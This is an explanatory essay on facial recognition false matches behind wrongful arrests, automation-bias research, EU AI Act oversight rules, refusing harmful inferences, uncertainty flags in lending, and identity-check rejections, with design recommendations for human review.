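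According to Thubron's *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her*, an investigator did check the match, comparing Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures with the suspect and concluding that her face, build and hairstyle fitted. But the police believed the software had also analysed the banks' security footage, when it had searched only with the picture on the fake card, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026). Fargo's police chief at the time also pointed out that having your photograph on a fake card doesn't mean you used it.

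So even a perfect comparison of the two faces would not have justified the arrest. The police needed to know whether Lipps had been in Fargo, and they could have found out from her bank records.

Other cases follow a similar pattern. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes Jalil Richardson, whom software flagged as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville. Richardson spent 86 days in jail, although he lived 400 miles away and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. According to the ACLU of Florida, which represents Robert Dillon, a search of licence plate records found no trace of Dillon's car near the crime, but the police left this out of their warrant application.

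ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after an incorrect facial recognition match. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The AI Incident Database records that the Washington Post had found at least eight by January 2025. Some of the increase may come from older cases that were discovered later. An ACLU lawyer says that police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, so the true number is probably higher. Nobody knows how many arrests followed a correct match, so we can't calculate an error rate from these counts.

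### "Investigative lead only"

Vendors and police departments often say that a match is only a lead, which officers must corroborate before arresting anyone. That rule didn't prevent the arrest in several of these cases. Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that vendors print such disclaimers on their products and that West Fargo and state policies forbid officers to rely on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the arresting officer in a Nevada case testified that a match needed corroboration and that he had none. Jacksonville's sheriff had said publicly that a match alone would not be grounds for arrest, but his office still pursued Richardson.

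These cases are a biased sample, since officers who heed the notice don't make the news. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo reportedly saw the same match for Lipps and declined to seek charges because nobody had corroborated it. The rule can therefore work where a department enforces it. But the notice under a search result has the same weakness as the disclaimer under a chatbot's answer, because it appears whether the match is right or wrong.

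Corroboration can also be weaker than it looks. In Richardson's case, the only investigative step Reason could identify besides the match was a photo lineup. The ACLU argues in Dillon's lawsuit that a false match will resemble the real culprit because the software searches for resemblance. A witness who picks that person out of a lineup therefore adds little independent evidence.

### How a verdict changes what people see

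People are worse at comparing strangers' faces than they tend to think. They typically get 20% to 30% of comparisons wrong in standard laboratory tests, and many professionals do no better. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether showing people an earlier verdict makes them less accurate. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw the label "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. The labels carried no information, because each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half.

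| | No label | Label said "same" | Label said "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "same" when the faces did match | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Said "same" when they did not | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Labels from a person or a computer changed how much resemblance volunteers required before they said two faces were the "same". Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels did not reduce volunteers' ability to tell the faces apart, though a small reduction is within the margins of error. Volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's, but both kinds of label swayed them equally.

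A face recognition algorithm's verdict seems to influence people more when the images are hard to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this effect with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. Blurred security camera images may have a similar effect.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an experiment in which people followed a system's mistakes even after giving their own answer first. The 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. They followed the system from a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times, and from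 a right answer to a wrong one 138 times. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by between 31% and 45% of its starting level, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

No group saw the system's verdict before answering, so answering first may still have helped. The faces also disappeared before the verdict arrived, so participants who disagreed with it couldn't look again. An interface that asks for an answer first should show both photographs again when the user and the system disagree.

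Participants would have scored 92.3% by accepting every verdict, but that score is not a good reason to leave the decision to the software. Half of the pairs really did match. In a police search, the culprit may not be in the database at all, and the software may still return the people who look most like him.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a real suspect beside three lookalikes that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. All three lookalikes were presumably innocent. Participants could answer "none of them", but 74% picked one of the three in one task and 57% did in the other.

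In the first task, each lookalike had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, but the scores didn't affect whom they picked. In the second, each face had a randomly assigned biographical note. Of the people who named someone, 51% chose the face labelled with a record of similar crimes, and 23% chose the one labelled with Coast Guard service. The first task used white faces and the second used black faces, so we can't tell from the experiment whether notes are more misleading than scores. The participants weren't police officers, though few officers who use these systems have formal training in comparing faces.

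Stewart and Kukucka suggest removing criminal records from the search results, hiding the scores at least until the examiner has recorded a decision, and showing the candidates one at a time. They also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had already died. An examiner who picks one of them has certainly made an error, so the department would learn how often its examiners are wrong. Most of these changes add no more than a few seconds, and removing the records adds no time for the examiner.

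If the examiner sees the system's output afterwards, a score may be better than just "match" or "mismatch". Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that people were equally accurate with either, but those who saw only the label were more likely to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

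### Is the second checker independent?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which an algorithm's verdicts influenced people who had been told to disregard them.

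The Article adds a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by searching a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A large exception covers policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person rule doesn't apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The rule also doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check when a customer logs in to a bank account.

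These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

The value of a second checker depends on whether she knows what the first one decided. In an invented example, each checker would confirm a quarter of false matches. Two checkers working independently would both confirm about one in 16. If the second knows that the first confirmed the match, and half the time goes along with it without checking, both would confirm about one in six.

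Curley and colleagues tested how knowing an expert's answer affects people's own identifications. They showed 195 people short videos of someone walking down a corridor, each followed by a photograph, and asked whether it was the same person. Before some of the photographs, participants read that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had already said yes or no.

When the photograph showed a different person, participants were right about 76% of the time after a false "yes", 79% with no earlier verdict and 83% after a correct "no". Only the advantage of the correct "no" was statistically significant. When the photograph showed the same person, a false "no" significantly reduced accuracy, from 82% to 76%. Participants with better face recognition skills were no less susceptible. These effects are modest, but the participants had no stake in agreeing with a stranger,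 and a junior officer checking her sergeant's work may find it harder to disagree.

The Act requires two people to verify the match "separately", but it doesn't expressly say that the second must not know the first's conclusion. Stewart and Kukucka recommend withholding that conclusion, which they call "blind verification". This should be easy to implement, because the software only has to hide the first answer until the second person has answered.

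Even blind checkers aren't fully independent, because a lookalike who fools one person will often fool another. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that people and algorithms also tend to make mistakes on the same faces. The second check would therefore be more useful if it covered something other than the face, such as where the suspect was at the time. Two people carefully comparing Lipps's photographs might both have wrongly decided that they matched, but her bank statements would have cleared her.

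### When refusing is better than asking

If a program predicts from a photograph that a job applicant is gay, the recruiter has nothing to check the prediction against, so an "Are you sure?" prompt can only make her think about it for longer.

People can lose their jobs, their families or, in some countries, their freedom when a system correctly guesses their sexuality. The weighing formula leaves out this harm because it assumes that accepting a correct output does none. Better accuracy and more careful users don't solve this. Systems shouldn't make such guesses at all, so refusal or a legal ban suits these outputs better than friction.

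Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to sort individuals by their inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and some sorting of biometric data in law enforcement.

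The list doesn't include disability, so this ban wouldn't stop a program from inferring a disability from the way someone walks, though other laws might. The ban also doesn't cover guessing someone's religion from their shopping. Designers therefore have to decide whether to refuse many such requests. They can ask whether the user could verify the answer without asking the person, and whether a correct answer could harm that person.

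A refusal should cover only the harmful inference. If a blind user asks what is in a photograph, the software can say that two men are holding hands at a party. It doesn't have to guess their sexuality. Refusing to describe the picture at all would deny the user what a sighted person could see in it.

### Withholding a prediction or flagging it

Some predictions about people are lawful and useful, but less reliable for some groups than for others. A lender's model, for example, may have less data on recent immigrants. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026; first released August 2025) compares two ways of handling such a model's doubtful predictions under British law. The software can withhold them, so that a person decides unaided, or show them with a yellow flag.

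Both methods need a measure of doubt, and the paper uses entropy. If the model gives a probability *p* that an applicant will repay, the entropy in bits is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy of a binary prediction, measured in bits, is 0 when the model assigns one outcome a probability of 100% and 1 when it assigns each outcome 50%. With a threshold of 0.81, the interface would withhold or flag every prediction with a probability between about 25% and 75%.

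The threshold is the same for everyone, but it can still affect groups differently. In a hypothetical example, it flags 100 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants from a majority group and 300 of 1,000 from a minority group. If the lender wrongly turns down an extra 5% of the flagged applicants in each group, the majority group loses five loans and the minority group loses 15.

Under British law, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding a model's uncertain outputs and flagging them both risk indirect discrimination, but that flagging is easier to defend. Flagging keeps everyone in the same process, while withholding moves some people to a slower, less consistent one and discards information that may have helped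 them. Because flagging is a less restrictive alternative, a lender would struggle to show that withholding is necessary. Sargeant and colleagues think neither method is likely to count as direct discrimination, because a model's uncertainty isn't a close enough proxy for race or sex.

Sargeant and colleagues make clear that this is a legal argument, not evidence that flags lead to better decisions. They worry most that a flag will prompt a lender to look again at an applicant the model tentatively favours, and that the lender will then refuse because of prejudice. They cite research in which most human overrides of a model were no better than random or favoured people who already had an advantage. If a particular lender's flags had this effect, flagging could be unlawful there too. They suggest training, more informative flags, or making staff record why they overrode the model.

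In *State v Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a program's prediction of reoffending if it came with five written warnings. Critics doubted that the warnings would make judges sceptical, because judges can do little to evaluate such a tool and the score still anchors their thinking. A flag on a doubtful prediction would at least be specific to the defendant.

### When users disclose something about themselves

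*Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) describes two tools from Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of gender-based violence. In 2017, Chayn launched a chatbot called Little Window, which answered questions and directed people to pages on Chayn's website. Chayn withdrew it in April 2020 after reading its chat logs. Many distressed users thought they were talking to a human, although it displayed notices saying otherwise.

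Passive notices failed here too, but this time the people at risk were the users themselves. A survivor who believes she has told a person about her abuser may wait for help that isn't coming. A warning doesn't help someone who is too distressed to take it in, even if she has a strong interest in heeding it.

In 2025, Chayn released Survivor AI, which helps people write requests to have intimate images removed from websites. It uses a language model but doesn't hold a conversation. It shows users the steps in advance, tells them which steps involve the model, and lets them go at their own pace. Chayn uses calming colours to convey warmth and avoids presenting the tool as a friend.

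This is a sensible response to what the logs showed, because it removes the feature that misled people instead of adding another notice about it. But the paper is a short case study that doesn't measure how survivors fared with either tool. The tools also serve different purposes, and someone who wants to talk at three in the morning may get less from a form than from a chatbot, even if she misunderstands what the chatbot is.

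For disclosures more generally, friction is probably most useful when the information is about to leave the conversation. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she is hiding from a former partner, and later asks it to write to a website. Before she sends the letter, the software could point out that it includes her new address and ask whether she wants to leave it in. She can answer immediately, and a mistake could put her in danger. Friction that made her prove or repeat her story before the assistant helped would burden her without protecting anyone.

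### People whom identity checks reject

A face check can also fail to recognise the right person, who then can't open her own account. In *Demographic Effects* (2019), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that false rejection rates often differed less than threefold between demographic groups and depended heavily on the algorithm. False match rates often differed by a factor of ten to more than 100. Those figures are too old to describe current products, so a bank should measure both rates, by group, for the system it uses.

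How much a false rejection matters depends mostly on what the person has to do next. Suppose a system rejects 1% of genuine attempts by one group of customers and 3% by another. Someone who logs in 200 times a year will fail about twice in the first group and six times in the second. The four extra failures take up just over a minute a year if each means spending 20 seconds entering a code, but eight hours if each means a two-hour visit to a branch. Group averages also don't show that the system rejects some people nearly every time, perhaps because an injury has changed their face.

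Having staff check rejected customers is less of a safeguard than it seems. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, people recognised fewer of the true matches when the pairs were labelled "different people" than when they were labelled "same person". Staff who know that the software has rejected a customer may therefore be more likely to reject her too. Howard and colleagues suggest that the opposite could happen at airports, where staff see so many false rejections that they start overruling every rejection.

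Staff may also miss impostors because they see so few. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched faces when only 10% of pairs were mismatched, but a quarter when 50% were. The alternative route should therefore rely on something other than the customer's face, such as a device she has registered.

### A police match and an account login

The six weighing questions show why a police match needs a hard stop and a login usually needs very little.

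| Question | Police match | Account login |
|---|---|---|
| How often are outputs wrong? | Unknown, and always when the culprit isn't in the database | Rarely for most customers, but often for a few |
| Can the user check the output? | Not reliably from the face, but often from other records | Yes, if the customer can prove who she is in another way |
| Can the action be undone? | No, because release doesn't give back a lost job or home | A rejection usually can, but a thief's withdrawal may not be |
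| What does delay cost? | Usually little, unless someone is in danger | Seconds, or much more if she needs money urgently |
| How often does the friction appear? | Once per proposed arrest | At every login, unless the bank limits it |
| Who bears the harm? | The person whom the software names | The customer, and the bank if it must refund her |

For a police match, the boundary is the arrest, or the warrant application if there is one. A detective should not be able to pass it alone. The department could require him to submit at least one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like, and a list of any evidence that the suspect is the wrong person. A second person who hasn't seen his conclusion would then review both. The detective should also record on the form which image the software searched with, because the Fargo police got this wrong.

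Suppose these steps take two working days, at a cost of $960 in staff time. A Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to Randal Quran Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail after a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Even if that sum covered all the harm, the steps would be worth their cost if they prevented one wrongful arrest in about 200 cases. When someone is in immediate danger, officers can still use the match as a lead to decide whom to look for and talk to first, without making an arrest.

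A customer who passes the face check on her usual phone should be logged in to her account immediately. If the check fails, the bank should offer another method after one or two attempts. It can save stronger checks for actions after login, such as paying a new recipient from a new phone. These would still be an obstacle to a thief who got past the login, without delaying a customer who only wants to see her balance.
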